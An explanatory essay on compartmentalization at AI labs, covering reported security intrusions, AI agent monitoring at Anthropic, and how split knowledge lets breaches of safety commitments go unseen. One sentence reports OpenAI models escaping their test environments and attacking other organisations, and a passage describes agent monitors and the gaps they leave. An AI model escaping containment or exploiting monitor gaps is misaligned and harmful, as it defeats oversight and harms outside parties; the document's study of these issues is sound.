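# Compartmentalization at AI labs and what any single employee can witness

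## What is compartmentalization, and why do AI labs use it?

Compartmentalization means dividing an organisation's confidential information into separate compartments and approving people for each one individually. Rank or general trustworthiness is not enough to get access. Armies and intelligence services have long worked this way. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now do so to differing degrees, because rivals and foreign states have strong reasons to want their secrets.

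Compartments are based on the need-to-know rule, under which people get only the information their own tasks require. Even an employee whom a background check has shown to be reliable doesn't get information they could do their job just as well without. When managers formally admit someone to a compartment, they "read in" that person, typically by giving them a briefing and adding them to an access list.

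Larch, an invented lab, has 400 staff in four teams and is building a model code-named Juniper. The training team manages the training run, in which thousands of chips process a huge amount of data for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output. The evaluation team runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can write working attack software or whether it deceives its users. The security team guards the machines and accounts, and the product team turns the finished model into something customers will pay for. Larch's own staff may start using Juniper to write code or analyse experiments long before any customer sees it. This is called internal deployment, and it can go on for months before a public release, or happen without one.

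If Larch has no compartments, all 400 people there can open the training team's notes and the evaluation team's scores. Suppose Larch then makes Juniper a compartment and gives 45 of them access. The evaluators among the 45 can send the model questions and record its answers, but they cannot see the data it learned from. The security team can see when an engineer opened a file, but not what the file contained. The head of product outranks nearly all of the 45 but cannot open the results folder, which a junior engineer on the training team can open. Real labs are less tidy than this, but OpenAI already restricts access to some of its work by project.

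### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A lab like Larch has two quite different things to protect, its model weights and its algorithmic secrets. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Algorithmic secrets are the lab's knowledge of how to build or train a model better, such as an architecture or a training method.

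A model's weights are stored in very large files. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. If Larch lets no more than one gigabyte a day leave the machines that hold Juniper, a thief would need 2,000 days to copy all the weights, or about 500 if he first compressed them to a quarter of their size. Larch can also encrypt the files, keep few copies and require two people to approve any transfer. Staff can still use Juniper and argue about it, because they can get its answers without having access to its weights. A lab can therefore guard its weights closely and still let most employees see most of what is going on.

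Limits on data transfers can't stop employees from leaking algorithmic secrets they remember. Suppose the training team finds that showing Juniper its data in a different order cuts the cost of the run by a third. An engineer could easily remember that and take it with her, perhaps to a better-paid job at a competitor. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes how often employees move between AI companies and how OpenAI tries to prevent even small leaks. Its trainers tell staff to wipe down whiteboards in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. A lab can reduce the risk of leaks by making sure that fewer people learn each secret.

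That protection reduces visibility far more, because the facts that explain how Larch built Juniper overlap with the facts that show whether Larch built it as promised. A safety commitment is a lab's stated promise about how it will test, secure, train or pace its models. Larch might have promised to keep certain data about pathogens out of training, or to halt the run at fixed points for tests. Someone would have to read the list of training data to check the first promise and the schedule of the run to check the second. A rival would want both documents. The overlap is only partial. The date of an evaluation, for example, would be of very little use to a competitor, and Larch could share it with all its staff without much risk. But a rule that restricts access to the whole project hides the harmless facts along with the valuable ones.

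Source code and design documents fall somewhere between. They are files, so copying controls apply in principle. But a person can read them, and a ten-page document leaks much more easily than two terabytes of model weights.

### The threat

Linwei Ding took this in-between kind of material. Google hired him in 2019 to develop software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the indictment, as ABC News reported in *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, he pasted confidential files into a note-taking application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account in roughly a year. The uploads began in May 2022, and Google's investigator confronted him in December 2023.

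Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024 and later widened the case, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year less one day in prison, above a standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

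Compartments would probably have prevented only part of Ding's theft, because his job gave him a legitimate reason to see some of what he took. His defence argued that much of the material was open to a wide circle of Google employees and contractors, as Infobae reported in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury did not accept this as a reason to acquit, but the argument points to a legal motive for compartments. American law protects a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that lets everyone read everything weakens its own position in court.

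The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI is a clearer case for restricting access. An outsider hacked into the company and took details about GPT-4, the model it released that year, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026. OpenAI says the hacker reached only channels on Slack, its internal messaging service, that were open to the whole company. If so, the restricted channels were not breached, but an intruder who gets hold of one employee's access can still read whatever is open to every employee. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written a memo that year warning that China could infiltrate the company, and he shared it with some board members after the intrusion.

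Such intrusions have continued. The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached internal systems, including a large shared code repository. In late October a startup, Cathedral Systems, claimed to have accessed Anthropic Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data in milder terms, mentioning business contacts and basic account records.

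Abdulrahman Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device, hidden in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), people in that room often discussed proprietary research, product plans and unpublished technical progress, and Alfozan was not authorized to enter it or join the meetings. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

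He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, and in November they told the court they knew of no evidence that he had done any of these things, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*.

In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors wrote that the engineer's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI, many of them about "what may be trade secrets" (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). At a hearing the next day, a prosecutor added that investigators had found trade-secret material on the computer. Having such material does not prove that he stole it, and the investigation continues.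 Prosecutors also cite his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI venture. In October they said he might have wanted to advance his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both (The Straits Times, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*).

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. William Pernik, who represented him in October, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the government had charged his client only under a recording statute. David Rizk, who represented Alfozan at the November hearing, said most if not all of the government's concerns would prove unfounded. The defence denies that Alfozan has any special or covert ties to the Saudi government. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now". The trial is due to begin on 20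 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Whatever a jury decides, the alleged method is directly relevant to compartmentalization. Prosecutors say a man outside a closed room tried to hear what people said inside it. Controls on copying weights would not prevent that, and OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). The complaint also says he asked an internal productivity tool where the company's leaders held their meetings. A search assistant of that kind makes broad access more dangerous than it used to be, because AI can read through a large archive that nobody had time to read, removing some of the protection its size once gave.

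In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, suggested that AI developers start by listing the proprietary data in their systems and who has access to it. A lab that makes this list and then starts removing people's access has begun to compartmentalize.

### RAND's security levels

The common scale for how well a lab protects itself comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 distinct ways an attacker might get at a model's weights, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a lab at each level could probably stop.

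| Level | Attacker the lab can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state-level hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

Insider threats first appear at level 3, so a lab has to treat its own staff as a possible threat well before it can claim to withstand a determined state. Nevo and colleagues thought that labs could not reach level 5 when they wrote, and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

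Later work has mostly extended RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND level for each dangerous capability that a model might reach. A Security Level 5 Task Force, formed in 2025, has been working out what the top level would require in practice. The most important extension for compartmentalization came in the security supplement to *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario from April 2025. RAND had graded only the protection of weights, but the supplement also rates labs on how well they protect their algorithmic secrets. A lab could raise its rating for weights considerably by locking down files and machines while its staff still knew roughly what their colleagues were doing, but raising its rating for algorithmic secrets means that staff know less about each other's work.

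### Staff as a source

Labs make safety commitments publicly but carry them out privately, so most of what outsiders learn about how they are carried out comes from documents the lab itself writes. Employees are one of the few sources that management does not edit. The Reuters investigation, for example, drew on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices and on years of internal complaints by employees, who objected that anyone with access to the code could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. They could make that complaint only because they had such broad access themselves. OpenAI disputes part of this account and says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores.

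A breach, meaning conduct that breaks a safety commitment, comes to light from inside a lab only if there is a witness, someone who has seen enough of the facts to recognise it. Courage and legal protection don't help an employee who never saw those facts. If Larch's evaluators skip a test they had promised to run on Juniper, a product manager who is not read in cannot report it, because she does not know which tests they had planned and may not know that Juniper exists.

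## What can an employee of an AI lab see today?

An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic can probably read a good deal of ordinary code and internal discussion, but not the details of the most valuable projects unless managers have given them access. The evidence for this is patchy. Much of it comes from anonymous insiders, some of whom have long objected to how their company handles security, though a few people have spoken under their own names. Much of the rest comes from the companies, which want to appear secure.

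### OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, described a system called "information tenting", in which each project has its own compartment, or tent. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarised the newspaper's report, OpenAI gave access only to team members read into the project, and the restrictions covered code, data and even conversations between teams. Tents separated even senior staff from one another, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

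One tent covered o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. OpenAI developed it in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. McKay writes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only employees cleared for o1 could discuss it in communal office space. The Decoder reports that the people working on o1 could discuss it only with colleagues who had access. Either way, a member of the team had to know who else was in the tent before bringing up a problem over lunch.

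Rules that strict made work harder. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Suppose a security engineer at Larch needs to know only which machines Juniper trains on. If Juniper has a single tent, her managers must either show her the training data and architecture too or leave her to guard machines she can't identify. The newspaper's source also said that OpenAI had since loosened the system, and that managers now give more people access to the particular things they need without showing them the rest.

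That loosening probably helps a potential witness less than it seems to. Under "everything or nothing", few people got into a tent, but each could see the whole project. With finer divisions, more people get in but each may see only one part, so the number who could recognise a breach may stay the same or even fall.

According to McKay, OpenAI began tightening access in the summer of 2024 and moved faster after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it had apparently built very cheaply. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Tents do little against distillation, because a rival can collect those answers through the public product.

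City AM reported that OpenAI said it was investing heavily in security and was not reacting to any specific incident. The details about o1 therefore remain unconfirmed. The various retellings aren't separate confirmation, since they all rely on the same newspaper's anonymous sources.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to mid-2025, including while it was finishing o1. Three weeks after leaving, he published a first-hand account under his own name, *Reflections on OpenAI*, on calv.info. He wrote that practically everything ran on Slack and that he received about ten emails in his whole time there. Senior executives regularly joined discussions there. OpenAI had a handful of Slack workspaces with different permissions, and it guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely than most information. He called the company "a very secretive place" and attributed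 this mainly to press attention. He regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it to staff.

He doesn't mention tents. He worked on Codex, a coding product, and says he learned how OpenAI trains large models "at a high-level". That is roughly what you'd expect a capable engineer outside the research tents to know. He knew how small experiments lead to big runs, but someone can know that without knowing what data went into a particular run or whether someone had postponed a test.

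French-Owen also says the company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in about a year, by the end of which he had been there longer than roughly 70% of his colleagues. An employee needs some knowledge of what the lab promised and how it normally works to recognise a breach. Most of OpenAI's staff in mid-2025 had had little time to learn either, regardless of which files they could open.

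The Reuters investigation of November 2026 makes OpenAI look much more open. The five people who spoke to Reuters said employees could look into many unrelated projects because OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo". French-Owen had also described a giant monorepo, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from anonymous sources. The five added that OpenAI had previously kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. A determined employee could therefore have learned a lot about the company's research without being on a research team.

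OpenAI pointed to the separate stores for its most sensitive work and said the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the critical details of its models, such as their weights. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work, NDTV reported.

These accounts are compatible if tents cover a few flagship projects and the monorepo holds most of the rest. The remaining dispute is over how much sensitive material lies outside the tents. The insiders complained about sensitive projects in general, while OpenAI spoke only of its most sensitive work, so both could be right. Timing may also explain some of the difference, since some of the complaints date from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, years before the tenting report. But the monorepo still existed in July 2026, when it was among the systems that Hacktron's researchers reached.

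Access to code helps a witness up to a point. Suppose Larch keeps the script for its pathogen tests in a shared repository. An engineer on the product team could find the script and see that someone switched it off on 3 March. She could not tell whether the evaluators ran the tests another way, or what scores Juniper got, because results are usually stored elsewhere. But she would have good grounds to ask, which she would not have without access to the code.

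OpenAI is tightening its systems further. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. In early November OpenAI announced another "internal security sprint", this time with Cathedral Systems, the startup that had just broken into Anthropic. It also raised rewards to as much as $172,000 for outsiders who report flaws, according to a company post quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*.

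Much of this security work need not reduce what staff can see. For example, Reuters' sources complained that OpenAI had not regularly checked for security holes in its sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where researchers stress-test new models. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Those reviews don't limit what an honest employee can see, but splitting the monorepo by project would.

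### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the company's approach to compartmentalization in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Anthropic had found changes to model architecture that make training more efficient, which it calls compute multipliers because they have the same effect as more computing power. Only people who need to know about a given multiplier learn about it. As a result, Amodei said, very few people could leak all of these secrets, and a larger number could leak one.

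He compared the method to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work, and he encouraged other AI companies to adopt it. He said that a 1,000-person company where everyone knows every secret is guaranteed to have both a leaker and a spy. Anthropic had about 150 people at the time and had introduced the measures over the previous few months.

Restricting who knows about multipliers can hide facts relevant to a safety commitment. Suppose Larch has promised to pause and test Juniper whenever its effective computing power, meaning raw computing power times the gains from better methods, has quadrupled since the last test. Larch then doubles the number of chips and adopts two multipliers, each worth a factor of 1.5. Effective computing power has grown by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 4.5, so the test is due. An engineer who knows about the chips and only one multiplier would calculate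 a factor of 3, and one who knows only about the chips would calculate 2, so neither would see a reason to pause. To tell that the test is due, an engineer would have to know about the chips and both multipliers.

Amodei's remarks are good evidence of what Anthropic did in 2023, since he was speaking on the record about a policy he controlled. But he had an interest in making his company sound well protected, although he admitted in the same interview that a state that made stealing the weights its top priority would succeed. We can't tell from the interview whether Anthropic, now far larger, still applies the rule the same way.

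The best clue to what Anthropic's staff discuss internally comes from an intrusion in October 2026. Human researchers at the AI startup Cathedral tried for a few days to get in and failed. Cathedral then used AI agents, which got in through flaws in third-party business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages. Some of the messages were about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), which retells a Washington Post story based on Cathedral's own report.

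Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. Anthropic said that Cathedral did not access source code or weights, and that it shut Cathedral out the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral sells AI security services to the US government and companies, so it has a commercial interest in an alarming report. But Alex Stamos, a security executive at another company who reviewed the findings at the Post's request, thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

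If Cathedral's account is right, Anthropic staff write about sensitive features of their models in Slack channels that an intruder could reach through the company's business software. That suggests they discuss these features fairly freely. We can't tell from this how many employees could read those channels, because a hacker who combines several weaknesses may see more than any single employee. The account is also consistent with Amodei's rule, since colleagues can discuss a model's behavior at length without mentioning the multipliers that made it cheaper to train.

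AI labs do separate model development from ordinary office work to some extent, but the line is less clear in practice. Infobae goes further and describes each lab as two companies, one that builds models inside a vault and another that pays salaries and chats on Slack with the same tools as any ordinary business. The same article counts Hacktron's entry into OpenAI as an intrusion that never touched the vault, although Hacktron reached the internal code repository. Slack also holds much that matters for safety commitments, because people discuss delays, doubts and test results there.

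NDTV reported that AI research grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their work freely, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to keep a relatively open research culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. A lab that cuts off all such discussion may lose researchers.

### Who is reported to see what

Security incidents are the one area where the record shows a lab telling its whole staff something it withheld from the public. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that OpenAI's executives told employees about a 2023 intrusion at an all-hands meeting that April and also informed the board. They did not announce it publicly, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The details came from anonymous sources who spoke to The New York Times, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed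 that the company had told its board and employees. The public found out in July 2024, more than a year after even junior employees had been told. Some employees began to question whether the company was protecting its technology properly.

According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, OpenAI has said it will regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI systems, and it released the first six in September 2026. Staff can read these reports, as can the public.

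Some basic facts about internal deployment are public. Anthropic's staff use its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, according to the company's August 2026 Risk Report, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). French-Owen recalled that several internal coding tools and three or four competing prototypes of Codex circulated at OpenAI before the company decided to launch one.

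| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | For o1, only people read in could see code and data, according to anonymous sources. Other runs: unknown. | Unknown. |
| Evaluation results | Unknown, apart from what the company publishes. | Unknown, apart from what the company publishes. |
| Internal deployment | A named former engineer saw several internal tools and prototypes before launch. Access to details of unreleased models: unknown. | Everyone can know that staff use the most capable models extensively, because the company has published this. Access to the details: unknown. |
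| Incidents | All staff heard about the 2023 intrusion, as the company confirmed. The public can read some reports of unexpected model behaviour. Other incidents: unknown. | Human reviewers see about 50 cases of suspicious agent activity a week, according to the company. Who else sees them: unknown. |
| Architecture | Anyone with code access could see technical details of many projects, according to anonymous sources. The company says it keeps critical model details elsewhere. | Only people who need a given efficiency gain know about it, and very few know them all, as the chief executive said in 2023. |

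The best-supported entries concern architecture, probably because a lab benefits from telling customers and investors how well it guards its designs. It benefits much less from explaining who may read a worrying test score, but an employee would need to see such scores to check most promises about testing.

OpenAI and Anthropic may not be typical. Linwei Ding's lawyers claimed that many people at Google could open the material he took, but this claim helped his defence. The material also concerned the software and machines for training models, so the claim is weak evidence of who could read evaluation results.

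Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to what its own employees get. If "comparable" means the access a typical employee has, the evaluators could miss the same things that employee does.

### AI search

An employee has always been able to open far more files than she could read. An engineer at Larch might have permission to see two million lines of code and five years of messages, but she follows only a dozen Slack channels and the code her team works on. With the same permissions, she can now ask an internal AI assistant which tests the lab ran on Juniper in March, and within a minute it can assemble an answer from files she didn't know existed.

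The clearest evidence that this works comes from people who misused it or were testing defences. In the Alfozan case, prosecutors say he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel. Hacktron's three researchers started on OpenAI's public developer forum and reached the internal code repository in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae. An honest employee who suspects something has the same kind of tool and is already inside the company.

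More of what people say at work is also becoming text, such as the meeting transcripts that Cathedral found at Anthropic. A few years ago, the only record of an eight-person meeting about whether to delay a release might have been the attendees' memories and one person's notes. If software transcribes the meeting and other staff can search the transcript, someone who wasn't invited could find the decision months later.

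But a properly built assistant shows people only what they already have permission to open, so it gives no access to a tent. Suppose the product manager at Larch asks whether the evaluators ran the pathogen tests on Juniper, and the assistant finds nothing. Perhaps nobody ran them, or perhaps the results are in a folder she can't see, in which case a properly built assistant won't tell her that the folder exists. She still doesn't know whether Larch kept its promise, and the search has probably left a record that she asked.

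The benefit to witnesses may also be short-lived. AI search helps thieves too, and the security team's natural response is to cut permissions until the assistant can find little. Some OpenAI employees already worry that a relatively open research culture becomes more dangerous as AI grows more capable.

### Work done by agents

AI agents are also taking over some of the work that employees used to watch each other do. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" corresponds to AL4 on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which means the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic said that none of the work it measured had reached AL5, the top level, where AI works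 with no human involved.

In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. An automated monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second automated system reviews what agents have already done and each week flags about 100,000 transcripts, or records of an agent's work, for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases, roughly one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts, then go to human reviewers.

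Anthropic produced all these figures itself, and it compiled its index from internal work records, including Slack, that outsiders can't inspect. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, had already reviewed earlier evidence from Anthropic on the same subject, in the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey results Anthropic cited were little evidence of the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. The September index uses a different method, so those criticisms don't apply to it, but they are still a reason not to treat 26% as a precise measurement.

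An employee could partly check some figures in the announcement. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety work. A safety researcher there knows roughly how much her own team used that week. But to check the 6%, she would also need to know how much every other team used and which work Anthropic counted as safety.

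Even if the numbers are only roughly right, they mean that fewer people could become witnesses. Imagine that in 2024 six evaluators at Larch spent two weeks questioning a model and reading its answers. All six knew which tests they had run and had some sense of how the model behaved. In 2026 one evaluator gives 40 agents a general instruction and reads a four-page summary the next morning. If her manager tells her to leave out the pathogen tests, only the two of them know. In 2024 the manager would have had to persuade six evaluators, or at least give them an explanation.

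Code review is changing in a similar way. A colleague normally reads an engineer's code before it goes into the company's systems, so reviewers routinely see what other people are building. By June 2026 Claude was writing so much of Anthropic's code that human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company in that position has an incentive to let machines do more of the reviewing, which saves time but means that fewer people read the changes.

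Agents leave far better records than people do. Six evaluators might remember the same two weeks of work differently, or not at all a year later. An agent's transcript can preserve the instruction it received, each step it took and the result, all with timestamps. An investigator who already suspects something could use it to reconstruct the work in more detail than any set of interviews would allow. Such logs are also a large part of the evidence needed to tell how far AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that public benchmarks can't show this and that it takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

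Logs are only useful to someone who is allowed to open them and knows what to look for. Anthropic built its monitors to catch agents that do something dangerous, either at once or gradually across many agents. If a human tells an agent at Larch to skip a test and it obeys, it has done nothing that kind of monitor would flag. If the evaluator never asks the agents to run the test, there is no transcript of it, and a reader of the logs would have to know which tests Larch had promised to notice that one is missing.

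## How can a breach be spread so that no employee sees the whole?

A single-fact breach is one that an employee can recognise from one fact alone. Suppose Larch has promised to run a pathogen test on every new model. An evaluator who finds out that nobody ran it on Juniper knows that Larch has broken its promise. In a joined breach, each fact looks innocent by itself, and someone has to put several together to see that anything is wrong.

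OpenAI staff have noticed shortcomings that were evident from a single fact. The people who tested GPT-4o in 2024 knew they were rushing, according to a Sun Journal report that year. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees later emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives ignored them, and months later OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations. When a breach can be recognised only by combining facts held by different employees, staff may never know enough to send such a warning.

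### A model that changes after its test

Larch has promised to evaluate Juniper before its own staff start using it. During a training run, the training team saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, every few days. On 4 May the team gives checkpoint 61 to the evaluators, who test it for two weeks and find nothing alarming. Meanwhile, the training team keeps training the model and adds a stage in which Juniper learns to operate other software by itself. On 1 June the product team installs checkpoint 74 as a coding assistant for all of Larch's staff, under the name Juniper.

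| Team | What it knows | What it doesn't know | Why it believes Larch kept the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Checkpoint 61 passed its tests. | Which checkpoint staff are using. | It finished testing Juniper two weeks before staff got it. |
| Training | Checkpoint 74 can do things that checkpoint 61 could not. | Whether the evaluators tested later checkpoints, and which one the product team installed. | It gave the evaluators a checkpoint in good time and assumes they asked for newer ones. |
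| Product | Staff are using checkpoint 74. | That the evaluators stopped at checkpoint 61, and what changed afterwards. | It has an evaluation report on Juniper with no warnings in it. |

To recognise the breach, someone has to know that the evaluators tested only checkpoint 61, that staff received checkpoint 74, and that the training in between changed the model substantially. The last fact matters because if the two checkpoints were nearly identical, most people would say that Larch had kept its promise. Nobody at Larch has lied, and a product manager who searches for Juniper's evaluation will find a genuine report and be reassured.

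In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints instead of the models it released. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were basically identical to the final models. That may well be true, but an employee outside the training team would have had no way to judge it.

Larch could make this breach much easier to spot by printing the checkpoint number on both the evaluation report and the notice announcing the new assistant. The product manager would then see 61 on one and 74 on the other, and she could ask why. A rival would learn almost nothing from the numbers.

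A promise about computing power can fail in a similar way. Suppose Larch has promised to get its directors' approval before it uses more than 10²⁶ operations, or calculations, to train Juniper. The main training team uses 7 × 10²⁵. A second team uses 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software scores the results. A third team uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to run an older model that writes practice problems for Juniper. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, 10% over the limit, but no team used more than 70% of the limit.

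To recognize the breach here, a witness would need three numbers and the exact wording of the promise. If the wording leaves out the practice problems, the total is only 9 × 10²⁵ and Larch is within its limit. The finance department pays for all the chips, but unless its staff have been read into Juniper, they can't tell which bills belong to it.

### Accident and design

Nobody planned the gap between checkpoints 61 and 74, but suppose Larch's research director knew that checkpoint 74 was untested and wanted staff to have it by June anyway. If she told the evaluators that their work was finished and the product team that Juniper had passed, every entry in the table would be the same as in the unplanned case.

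The director knows all the facts, so a deliberately split breach always has at least one witness, though an unwilling one. She also has to give instructions that people may remember later. An accidental breach may have no witness, but it's easier to uncover because nobody is hiding it. An engineer who asks both teams which checkpoint they used will get an honest answer from each.

Compartments make the director's job easier. If the engineer asks about the checkpoints, the director doesn't have to invent an excuse, because "you aren't read in" is an ordinary answer at Larch. An honest manager protecting a trade secret would say the same. Some state programmes have deliberately divided knowledge to hide violations, but the better-studied corporate and engineering failures are mostly accidental, at least at first.

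### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "structural secrecy" for the accidental kind in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets, had failed in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, but it was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

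Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for how an organisation's division of work, upward reporting and reliance on specialist language can keep people from understanding what their colleagues know, even if nobody is hiding anything. She devotes a chapter to it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996). *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, describes it more narrowly as a lack of communication within the layers of NASA's administration.

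After working through the original records of the Challenger disaster, Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, called it "a mistake, not misconduct". She found that NASA's managers had followed every launch rule, although most people believed they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. She also found that the engineers who protested the night before the launch had themselves repeatedly recommended flying with damaged O-rings.

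The engineers grew more worried during 1985, but they kept classing the boosters as an acceptable risk in the formal reviews, because NASA expected numbers and they had only a suspicion. A senior manager reading them would have seen the recommendation but little of the worry behind it. He also had a lot else to read, since each launch involved paperwork for 60 million components.

An early clue came in January 1985, when a shuttle that had stood through three nights of about 20°F returned with the worst O-ring damage so far. The engineers suspected the cold but couldn't prove it, and they didn't expect such weather again. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly recalled that there was "no scramble to get temperature data".

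Thirty-four people took part in the teleconference before the Challenger launch, and its main subject was the engineers' objection. The managers had heard the warning but disagreed with the engineers about what the evidence showed, so Challenger is an imperfect example of a joined failure. For an AI lab, the case suggests that letting more people see a worrying result won't be enough if they have learned to regard such results as normal. A lab with compartments also has formal secrecy in addition to structural secrecy. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book on a US government patient-safety site, mentions both, noting that knowledge was scattered among silos and that people within them tended to be secretive.

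### The ignition switch

The General Motors ignition switch case is closer to Larch's checkpoints. In 2014 GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the company had taken more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags.

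Valukas found that the engineers who dealt with complaints about stalling knew the switch moved too easily. They classed this as an inconvenience to customers because a driver could still steer and brake with some effort. They didn't realise the airbags would lose power. Other GM staff were investigating crashes in which airbags had failed to open, but they didn't know about the switch. The company's lawyers were settling claims over some of the same crashes. In early 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper who had examined one fatal crash wrote a report linking the switch to the airbags. GM had a copy in its files, but the people investigating the airbags didn't use it for years.

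In 2006 Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved a stronger version but kept the same part number. Investigators who later compared older and newer cars therefore assumed that both had the same switch and ruled it out as the cause. In 2013 an expert working for a dead driver's family took several switches apart and found the difference. At Larch, the name Juniper misleads people in the same way, because it covers both checkpoint 61 and checkpoint 74.

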